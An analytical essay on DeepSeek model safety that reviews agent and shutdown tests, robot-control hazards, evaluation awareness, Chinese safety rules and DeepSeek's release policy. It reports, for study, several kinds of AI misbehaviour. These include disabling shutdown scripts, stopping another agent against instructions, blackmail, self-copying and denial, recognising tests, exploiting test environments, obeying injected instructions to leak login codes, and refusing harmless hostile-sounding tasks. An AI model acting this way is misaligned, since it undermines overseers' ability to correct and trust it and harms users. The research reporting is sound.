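Refusal tests don't cover the harm an agent can do while carrying out a reasonable request. Filters for dangerous text may miss it too, because a command to delete a file looks much the same whether or not the user wanted the file deleted.

Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that harm can now arise at any point while a model carries out a task, not only in its final answer. He argued that training a model to behave well is therefore not enough, and that someone must also monitor it while it works.

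The model may respond differently to harmful requests once it has tools. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested V4 Flash on two tasks involving a student. The first was harmless but worded in a hostile-sounding way, and the model refused it without using any tools. The second was framed innocently but called for something harmful, and the model wrote a bulletin based on cultural stereotypes, emailed it and posted it on a public forum. After researchers added a method that corrects the model's reasoning, it published a positive bulletin for the harmless task and refused the harmful one.

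This is one example, not a measured rate, but it shows why a high refusal score can mislead. V4 Flash responded to the wording of the tasks and missed what they would do. A developer could raise such a model's refusal score on standard tests by making it more sensitive to alarming words, but this would make it worse at both tasks.

Agents can also follow an attacker's instructions. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1 tried to send users' two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

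Fangcun concentrated on agents, with 34 evaluations of whether V4.1-Flash-1017 would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. Fangcun ran its tests through the public API from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version only on 17 October, so the tests of it took at most nine days. The earlier tests presumably covered the older models Fangcun used for comparison.

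The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to potentially dangerous tools. In some areas it approached or matched leading closed models, according to Global Times. But Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution", according to The Straits Times. In one long task, Fangcun told it not to interfere with another AI agent, but it stopped that agent's program to free up memory.

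Even rare lapses like these matter when a model has so many users. In the week after its release, V4.1-Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers many models. Fangcun said this made it the most-used model there.

### Shutdown tests

The most widely reported results are about shutdown. When Fangcun warned V4.1-Flash-1017 that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software for shutting it down in 39 percent of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro-0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

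These numbers seem less unusual when compared with older results for American models. In May 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave several models a series of mathematics problems. After the third problem, the model received a message that its computer would soon shut down, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself from being shut off* (2025). The model could allow the shutdown, or change the shutdown script and continue with the remaining problems. Palisade ran the test with and without an instruction to allow the shutdown.

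| Model | Tester | Resisted without instruction or guardrails | Resisted with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Palisade | 79% | 7%, told to allow shutdown |
| OpenAI Codex-mini | Palisade | more than 12% | 12%, told to allow shutdown |
| Google Gemini | Palisade | 9% | none, told to allow shutdown |
| Anthropic Claude | Palisade | 3% | none, told to allow shutdown |
| V4-Pro-0813 | Concordia AI | 40% | 12%, with guardrails |
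| V4.1-Flash-1017 | Fangcun | 39% | 2%, told to allow shutdown |

The 79 percent figure for o3 comes from Verkkouutiset's *Kone teki jotain, mitä sen ei pitäisi*. The three groups used different tests, so small differences in the table mean little. Palisade's 7 out of 100 for o3 is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 14 percent, and the low end of that range is barely above the 2 percent for V4.1 Flash. The similar rates for the two DeepSeek models also don't rule out an improvement between August and October.

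DeepSeek's models resisted shutdown far more often than Claude or Gemini but far less often than o3, so the problem is not specific to DeepSeek. Rates this high are also not inevitable, since Claude and Gemini models rarely resisted even a year earlier. However, the American results are from 2025, and newer American models may behave differently.

Other troubling behaviour appeared in American models first. Verkkouutiset reported that in a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails revealing an engineer's affair and used this to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and later denied it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*. Google DeepMind added the risk of models resisting shutdown to its safety framework in September 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Google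 AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that his company wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models and had not found any specific to DeepSeek.

People disagree about why models do this. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the American company AE Studio, argued that o3 had worked out that staying on would help it achieve its other goals. According to Blaze Media, Palisade suggested instead that training may reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. Dong similarly said of agents in general that a model in reinforcement learning may discover strategies its developers did not expect, some of which cross limits people have set.

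Telling V4.1 Flash to allow shutdown lowered the rate from 39 to 2 percent, which favours Palisade's explanation that the original instructions were unclear. The testers had given the model a task to finish and warned it that it would be interrupted, without saying which should come first. If the model had a firm aim of staying on, a single instruction would probably not have lowered the rate so much. But unclear instructions do not explain the remaining 2 percent.

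Even that rate could matter to a company with many agents. If each shutdown independently has a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n shutdowns is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which reaches about 51 percent after 35 shutdowns. In practice, a company can avoid much of the risk by keeping the shutdown software where the agent cannot change it. The models in these tests could disable the software only because the testers had left it within their reach.

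### Safe in chat, unsafe with a robot

A newer comparison is less favourable to DeepSeek. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven tasks in a laboratory or a family kitchen. Each instruction was harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous to carry out. In one task, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free place to put it is a child's toy box. In another, the robot has to put items that need cooling into a fridge meant for chemicals, and one of the items is a Salmonella culture.

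Alt presented every task in six ways, ranging from asking the model what an imagined robot should do to having it control a simulated robot arm while receiving new camera images. The information about the danger was available in all six. If a model declined, the operator pushed back up to three times, for example by claiming responsibility for the decision.

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the robot |
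|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10 percent in every setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11 to 31 percent without a clear trend. In chat, V4.1 Flash was as safe as the two OpenAI models, so chat tests alone would not have revealed the difference.

In 73 percent of unsafe cases across all six models, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. The models also gave way to pressure from the operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. Training V4.1 Flash further on laboratory hazards would therefore do little good if it doesn't act on the hazards it already identifies.

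Alt's comparison is limited because it used only eleven tasks and ran the models with little reasoning. It also counted answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, which could favour the closed models. Such filters probably don't explain most of the gap, though, because a command to put down a knife looks harmless and would be unlikely to trigger them. Some of the safest models also refused tasks that had no hazard.

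The results show that agent safety is weaker in some developers' models than in others. The study can't establish whether the difference comes from releasing weights, different training priorities or something else the Chinese developers share, because all three open-weight models it tested are Chinese and all three closed ones are American.

### Models that recognise a test

Both Chinese groups found that newer DeepSeek models behaved more safely than earlier ones. They also found that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, which is a reason to be cautious about that trend.

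Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, such as a remark that the scenario looks artificial. Concordia AI checked its test records for such signs and often found them in two well-known kinds of test, which examine whether a model resists shutdown and whether an agent turns against its operator. These tests produced some of the most alarming results.

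A November study from Fudan University in Shanghai found that some leading Chinese and Western models, including ones from DeepSeek and Meta, could recognise safety tests, according to dnoticias.pt.

Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, in which case the true rate of shutdown resistance would be higher than 40 percent. The true rate would be lower if the model instead treats an artificial scenario as a puzzle whose expected solution is to disable the shutdown script. The published rates alone don't show which effect is stronger.

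In Concordia AI's other tests, which were meant to measure ability, V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task in the normal way. Few of these attempts found an exact shortcut, so they probably did not change the scores much. Fangcun saw the same kind of behaviour when V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program.

Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so he placed one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one. Developers also train models on web pages, some of which describe well-known tests, so a newer model may score better partly because it has learned what a safety test looks like. Testers could check this by giving the April, August and October versions the same new scenarios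 and comparing only the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test.

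## Chinese safety rules and DeepSeek's release policy

China already had binding rules for public chatbots when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Providers had to test what their models would say and which questions they would refuse. Most of the required test questions concerned political content and discrimination, and none had to concern biological weapons or malware. DeepSeek's policy for releasing weights covers such dangers, but the company did not publish it until December 2026.

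### What the law required of a chatbot

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It took effect on 15 August 2023. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the regulator issued the measures with six other government bodies and that they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

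Providers must keep their content in line with "socialist core values" and not spread illegal or false information, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires them to respect other people's health, privacy and reputation, and to make their services more transparent and accurate.

Article 17 adds duties for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as a general chatbot with millions of users. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, according to *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm thought that companies using generative AI for business products, security tools or scientific research might be exempt.

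These rules apply to services, so they covered DeepSeek's website and app in China. They probably did not cover the R1 weights that the company published for download, because a file of weights is not clearly a service. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights becomes a provider with the same duties, but someone who runs the weights privately or abroad does not.

### Thirty-one risks

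The measures don't explain how to carry out the security assessment. That was left to TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published on 29 February 2024, was the current guidance when R1 appeared. It sets the standard for the Article 17 assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 also meant it to help regulators judge how safe a service is.

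The document became the basis for a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. A Beijing subsidiary of DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect in November 2025. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, so translators use both terms for these rules.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The list is older than R1, since TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* already referred to 31 risks in October 2023. Providers must build two sets of test questions based on these risks, one to check whether the model's answers contain any of them and another to check whether the model refuses questions it should refuse. The table's last two columns are calculated from the minimum number of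 questions for each risk in the 2025 standard.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Content questions required | Refusal questions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 | none |
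| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, privacy, reputation | 140 | none |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate medical or financial information | 40 | none |

The content set must have at least 2,000 questions and the refusal set at least 500. Providers can therefore choose the subjects of 870 content questions and 160 refusal questions. They must update both sets at least once a month.

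Providers must also have a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. They need at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other groups. DeepSeek's filter fits this requirement well because it checks for keywords before it sends an answer to V3 for review.

A third set consists of at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. They must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that refuses every political question would fail, so developers have to train their models to give acceptable answers. This may help explain why CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated party narratives rather than only avoiding political subjects.

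### What the tests can miss

The 31 risks don't include biological, chemical or cyber misuse. The closest are the promotion of terrorism, the promotion of violence, harm to national security and danger to another person's health. A provider could write a question about nerve gas to test for terrorism, but could also fill the whole quota with questions about extremist propaganda. Other Chinese laws forbid making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computers, and the first group ends with a general entry for any other illegal content. A regulator could therefore object to a chatbot that gives instructions for a weapon, but the provider doesn't have to test for this in advance.

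The pass mark also allows serious failures, because it requires only 90 percent of the sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. Suppose a provider tests 2,000 answers, 50 of them about terrorism, and all 50 are unacceptable. Those failures make up 2.5 percent of the sample, so the model could give another 150 unacceptable answers and still pass.

The national standard applies its 90 percent rule to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct output before any further processing, so a provider can't meet the rule by filtering the output of an unsafe model. Under the standard, training should also treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality, for example by fine-tuning on safety data that covers all 31 risks. Although the rules were written for services, downloaded copies of a model keep the benefit of such training.

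The standard requires providers to watch for adversarial attacks while they run a service, but its instructions for building the test sets do not require jailbreak prompts. A developer could thoroughly prepare a model for plain questions and still leave it with the weakness to jailbreaks that Cisco found in R1.

The rules also affect the model before post-training. Providers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. They must then filter the data they keep. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. If a developer follows these rules, the political limits become part of the weights and remain when someone runs the model abroad without filters.

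Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, warns that regulators may struggle to enforce the stricter parts because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly. R1 scored poorly on an outside test based on Chinese standards, but the test was not the official assessment, so the score doesn't show that DeepSeek broke the rules.

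Huawei and Zhejiang University later produced a "safe" version of R1. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reported that it was designed to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour. That description closely matches the first two groups of risks and implies that Huawei thought the original R1 needed more training to meet Chinese expectations.

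### Promises about greater dangers

In December 2024, DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments that were broader than the law. Besides red-teaming, they include openness about what frontier models can and can't do, and internal structures for keeping the systems secure, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. DeepSeek released R1 a month later without publishing a safety evaluation, so the commitments had no visible effect on that release.

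After the release of V3.2, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, noted that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. Its author wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before each release and to follow published rules, as the large American developers had promised.

By then the Chinese government's advisers had begun to discuss the same dangers. In September 2025 TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The framework warns that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it.

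The framework also recommends keeping sensitive information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, which is one of the few protections that could still work after someone has downloaded a model. Against loss of control, it recommends circuit breakers and a way to stop a system with one click. These would help with a hosted service, but a developer cannot use them to stop a copy running on someone else's computer. For open-weight models, the framework only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread.

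None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become binding quickly, because TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control political content, and they don't expect that to change.

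Webster suggests several reasons why the Chinese government has not banned the release of powerful models' weights. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with a downloaded model, because people in China can hardly reach a large audience online without passing identity checks and surveillance. Open models also bring Chinese companies users and prestige abroad. And because these companies have too few chips to serve all their users while training new models, they benefit when other companies run their models. By this argument, the export controls encourage companies to release weights, which is the kind of release that is hardest to make safe.

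Chinese officials may also feel that they have time. Chinese experts told Webster that a follower can expect American companies to run into new dangers first, and can stop its own releases before they reach the same point. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source development but also for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not decided what limits to set on releases, which left DeepSeek to set its own.

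### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of very capable models. It covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, gives the most detailed account.

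The policy overlaps little with the 31 risks in the national standard. "Systemic risk" is a term in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That code is also the main basis for *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the American research group METR. DeepSeek may have written its policy partly for foreign customers and regulators.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers must assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but rarely tries from one that does so readily. This distinction is useful for the hosted service but less so for downloaded weights, because fine-tuning can change what a model tends to do.

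DeepSeek therefore assesses downloadable models and its hosted service separately. Before it releases weights, it must test the model without the filters it uses on its hosted service. TechNode and Yicai report that this requirement applies to every model intended for download, while Zhidongxi lists it only for more capable models.

This is an improvement on R1, whose safety DeepSeek defended by pointing to a filter that downloaded copies lacked. But a tougher test would also use fine-tuning to remove the model's trained refusals before measuring how much it can help with an attack. None of the three news reports mentions such a requirement.

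### The three levels

DeepSeek assigns a model a level in each of the four areas by comparing it with other developers' models. A model could be at a low level for chemistry and a higher one for cyber attacks.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without filters and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
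| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin |

A red line is a degree of risk that DeepSeek says it will not accept. The three levels only determine how much scrutiny a model needs, although Zhidongxi introduces them as "three red lines". For L3, the remaining risk must be clearly below the red line, and DeepSeek must record the margin internally. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

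For L2, DeepSeek also has to prefer protections that still work after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned a procedure is harder to turn into a weapon than one that refuses to describe it. But filtering is difficult because much of the same biology and chemistry is useful in medicine.

The policy also relies on licences and terms of use that cover all four kinds of harm. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's choice of the MIT License, which does not restrict what people use a model for. According to Stanford HAI, V3's original licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but the later R1 licence did not. A stricter licence would give DeepSeek a legal argument against companies that misuse its models, but it would do little to deter criminals.

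### How a release moves the threshold

L1 depends on what other people can already download, so the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model. A simplified example with invented scores shows what follows from this. Suppose a single score s measures a model's ability in cyber attacks. Let O be the score of the strongest open-weight model and F the score at which a model reaches the frontier:

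- L1: s < O
- L2: O ≤ s < F
- L3: s ≥ F

At the start, O is 60 and F is 90. DeepSeek then develops three models, A, B and C.

| Model | Score | Strongest open model before release | Level | Strongest open model after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 60 | L1 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | L2 | 70 |
| C | 69 | 70 | L1 | 70 |

Model A is just below the best open model, so DeepSeek can release it without asking the committee. Model B needs the committee's approval. Once B is released, C counts as L1, although it scores ten points higher than A on capability and would have been L2 before B's release. By approving B, the committee has in effect lowered the requirements for every later model that scores below 70, even one with weaker refusals than B.

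Releases by other companies have the same effect. If a rival publishes a model that scores 80, DeepSeek's next model can score 79 and still be L1, even though DeepSeek has never approved a model that capable. Similarly, a model that scores 92 is L3 while the frontier, F, is 90, but only L2 after an American company raises F to 100.

The idea behind this is sensible. If criminals can already download a model that scores 70, withholding one that scores 69 protects almost nobody. In that case, the extra danger from C, called its marginal risk, is close to zero. The argument is weaker if C costs much less to run than B, because more people could then afford to use it for attacks. DeepSeek's models are often cheap for their ability, so this is a realistic concern.

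The argument is also weaker for a series of releases. Suppose DeepSeek and its rivals raise the best open score from 60 to 110 in five steps of 10 points each, while the frontier stays ahead. Each step may seem small enough to approve, even though together they add 50 points.

DeepSeek has anticipated this problem. For each possible harm, its assessors must record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. The cumulative contribution should show the 50 points. But Zhidongxi reports no maximum for it, so any limit would have to come from the red lines.

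A fixed red line could stop the rise, but L1 models do not need a red-line analysis. If the red line in the example is at 75 and a rival releases a model that scores 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 79 would be L1 despite being past the line. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk should still prevent its release, but only if someone checks whether its risk is unacceptable.

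Concordia AI found V4-Pro-0813's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably have been L1 throughout under the new policy. At that level, the committee would not have had to approve it, even though adaptive attacks sharply lowered its safety scores. R1 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out and might well have been L2 in some areas. In that case, DeepSeek would have had to test it without filters before releasing it, and judging by the company's later figures, most jailbreaks would have worked.

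### Who judges the safety margin

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee makes the decision and also supervises the policy as a whole. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from the company's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts, according to Yicai.

DeepSeek itself sets the red lines, measures the risk and decides whether the margin between them is large enough. This is normal for a company policy, and the staff who built a model know it best. But some committee members work on products that a delayed release would hurt, and the company plans to list its shares in 2027. Yicai doubts that developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. Zhidongxi adds that there is no established way to quantify a safety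 margin.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, which will let outsiders check some of its work. The card has to state which risk areas the company assessed, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), give the reasons for the release, and describe the training data. If DeepSeek does this, it will disclose much more than before. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires its data.

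DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally, so the model card may not include it. Outside evaluation doesn't seem to be compulsory either. An evaluation like Concordia AI's would be far more useful for an L3 model if the testers finished before release.

### Thresholds in other companies' policies

American companies also let their rivals' progress influence their safety promises. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

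Anthropic and DeepSeek both take rivals into account, Anthropic when deciding whether to keep developing a model and DeepSeek when deciding how carefully to examine weights before publishing them. In both cases, a company that is behind has fewer obligations, and one developer's release can loosen the rules for another. A mistake by DeepSeek has more lasting consequences because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas Anthropic can later add protections to a hosted model or withdraw it.

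The alternative is to set fixed thresholds. In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. These lines don't move when a rival releases a model, so they avoid the problem in the example above. They are harder to set, though, because someone has to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, whereas DeepSeek's comparison with other models requires only a set of tests and a list of competitors.

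In November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, according to Yicai. These decisions slowed both companies' work, which makes them stronger evidence of commitment than a written policy. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested in a similar way. The measures that ifeng lists also apply to releases rather than training, so DeepSeek could continue developing a dangerous model while keeping the weights private.

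Chinese developers' decisions about releasing weights have so far had more to do with business than safety. In 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API, then released the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the Qwen 3.6 weights for commercial reasons, because it has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba followed Moonshot in asking for a share of the revenue when other companies run its models. The day after DeepSeek's announcement, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode.

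Tencent and Z.ai have worked with outside evaluators to assess the risks of their models, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. Such an assessment does not commit a company to withhold a model that does badly on it.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so under DeepSeek's policy these companies' decisions affect its own releases. Webster reports that an American and British government analysis found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Moonshot released the weights anyway. If Kimi K3 is the strongest open-weight model for cyber attacks, DeepSeek can treat any slightly weaker model as L1.

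## Whether a shortage of computing power or different norms explains the weak safeguards

One way to test an explanation is to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. If the trade-off explanation is right, DeepSeek's engineers would have given R1 much stronger safeguards if they'd had plenty of chips and a secure lead. If the norms explanation is right, they would have used the extra chips for something else, and only a different law, market or culture would have changed the result. If the open-release explanation is right, R1 would have been safer if DeepSeek had not released the weights.

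Nobody can rerun January 2025, but the explanations lead to different expectations about things people can observe:

| Observation | Trade-off | Norms | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with plenty of chips | Firm safeguards | Depends on their norms | Weak if they publish weights |
| Other Chinese developers | Weak | Weak in the same places | Weak if they publish weights |
| Cost of training refusals | High enough to slow a developer down | No prediction | No prediction |
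| Refusals on Chinese politics | As weak as the others | Firmer than the others | As weak as the others |
| Change over time | Better once chips arrive or the lag shrinks | Better once expectations change | Little change while weights stay open |

The trade-off explanation combines two causes, being behind rivals and being short of chips. Chinese companies face both, but Meta and xAI have had to catch up with rivals while owning enormous numbers of chips.

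### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea behind the trade-off explanation into mathematics. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and μ.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the winner's AI works without causing a disaster.
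- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends heavily on what the teams know.

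Suppose first that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Cutting safety a little raises its chance of winning but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues find that these effects balance when

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team chooses less safety than a strong one because it would probably lose otherwise.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

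s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e, so the smaller its lead, the more risk it has to take.

Take two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The leader has 1.5, and the follower has either 1.4 or 0.9:

| | Narrow gap (0.1) | Wide gap (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety, teams know only themselves | 0.83 | 0.83 |
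| Follower's safety, teams know only themselves | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Leader's safety, teams know everything | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Follower's safety, teams know everything | 0.025 | 0.15 |

Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the follower's choice when everything is known. The last row assumes that the follower stays just close enough to keep the leader under pressure, which puts its safety at s − Δ.

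Falling further behind makes the follower more reckless when each team knows only its own capabilities. When both teams also know each other's, a wider gap makes both more careful, because the follower would have to give up nearly all its precautions to catch up. With the narrow gap, the leader wins with an AI that has an 87.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the teams didn't know their own capabilities, both would choose complete safety in this example. Armstrong and colleagues call this surprising, since more information usually helps people make better decisions.

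### How well DeepSeek fits the model

DeepSeek and its rivals publish their test scores, so the case in which all developers know one another's capabilities fits better. In that case, a follower should take the most risks when it is close to the leader. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it was much easier to jailbreak than V3, which had trailed American models by seven to ten months. But the V4 preview was about eight months behind, and nearly every jailbreak worked on it, so the pattern does not hold.

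Some of the model's other assumptions fit DeepSeek's case badly. AI development has no single finish line, and millions of people used DeepSeek's models even though they weren't first. In the model, only the winner's AI can do harm, but a follower's open weights can do harm too. DeepSeek also published its methods in detail, which a team that feared a rival's success would be unlikely to do.

Skimping on safety is more tempting than the model implies. In the model, a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as everyone else. But if someone uses R1 to write malware, most of the damage falls on strangers, and DeepSeek loses little.

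The assumption that matters most for DeepSeek is that safety is expensive. In the model, complete safety costs a whole unit of capability. Suppose it costs only k units, so that the score is c − ks. Dividing by k gives c/k − s, which means that a lead of Δ now works like a lead of Δ/k, and the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / (ke).

With the narrow gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, the calculated level of safety is 0.125 when k is 1 and 1.25, which is more than complete safety, when k is 0.1. So if safeguards take few resources, even a close race gives a developer little reason to leave them out.

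### What safeguards cost

V3's entire post-training took less than 0.2 percent of its reported GPU-hours. The real amount was higher, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* leaves out earlier research and experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented American model, explains why this omission matters for post-training in particular. Its developers had to run each stage several times to find good settings, and testing a reasoning model takes a lot of computing power because its answers are so long. Still, if V3's post-training had taken 20 times the reported amount, it would have been only about 3.5 percent of the total.

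Refusal training can be cheaper still. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples in 10 to 15 minutes with eight Nvidia H200s, or less than two GPU-hours. The larger cost was to the model's reasoning. Other groups have since measured this cost on models up to the size of R1:

| Study | Model trained | Change in safety | Change in ability |
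|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | s1.1, 32 billion parameters | Harmful answers down from 60.4% to 0.8% | Average of three reasoning tests down 30.9 points |
| Huang and colleagues, reasoned refusals | s1.1, 32 billion parameters | Harmful answers down from 60.4% to 30.8% | Same average down 7.1 points |
| *COSMO-RL* | R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion | Harmful answers on HarmBench down from 69.5% to 0.5% | Two tests down 1.0 and 1.4 points, three up by 7 to 9 |
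| Zhang and colleagues | Full R1 | Refusals of risky questions up 13.4 points | Graduate-level science down 1.8 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Full R1 | Safe answers up from 94.6% to 98.8% | General knowledge down 1.3 points |

*COSMO-RL* (2025) covers training reasoning models to be safe without making them less capable. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 examples. They mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning so that the models would not forget how to reason. Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points across the series.

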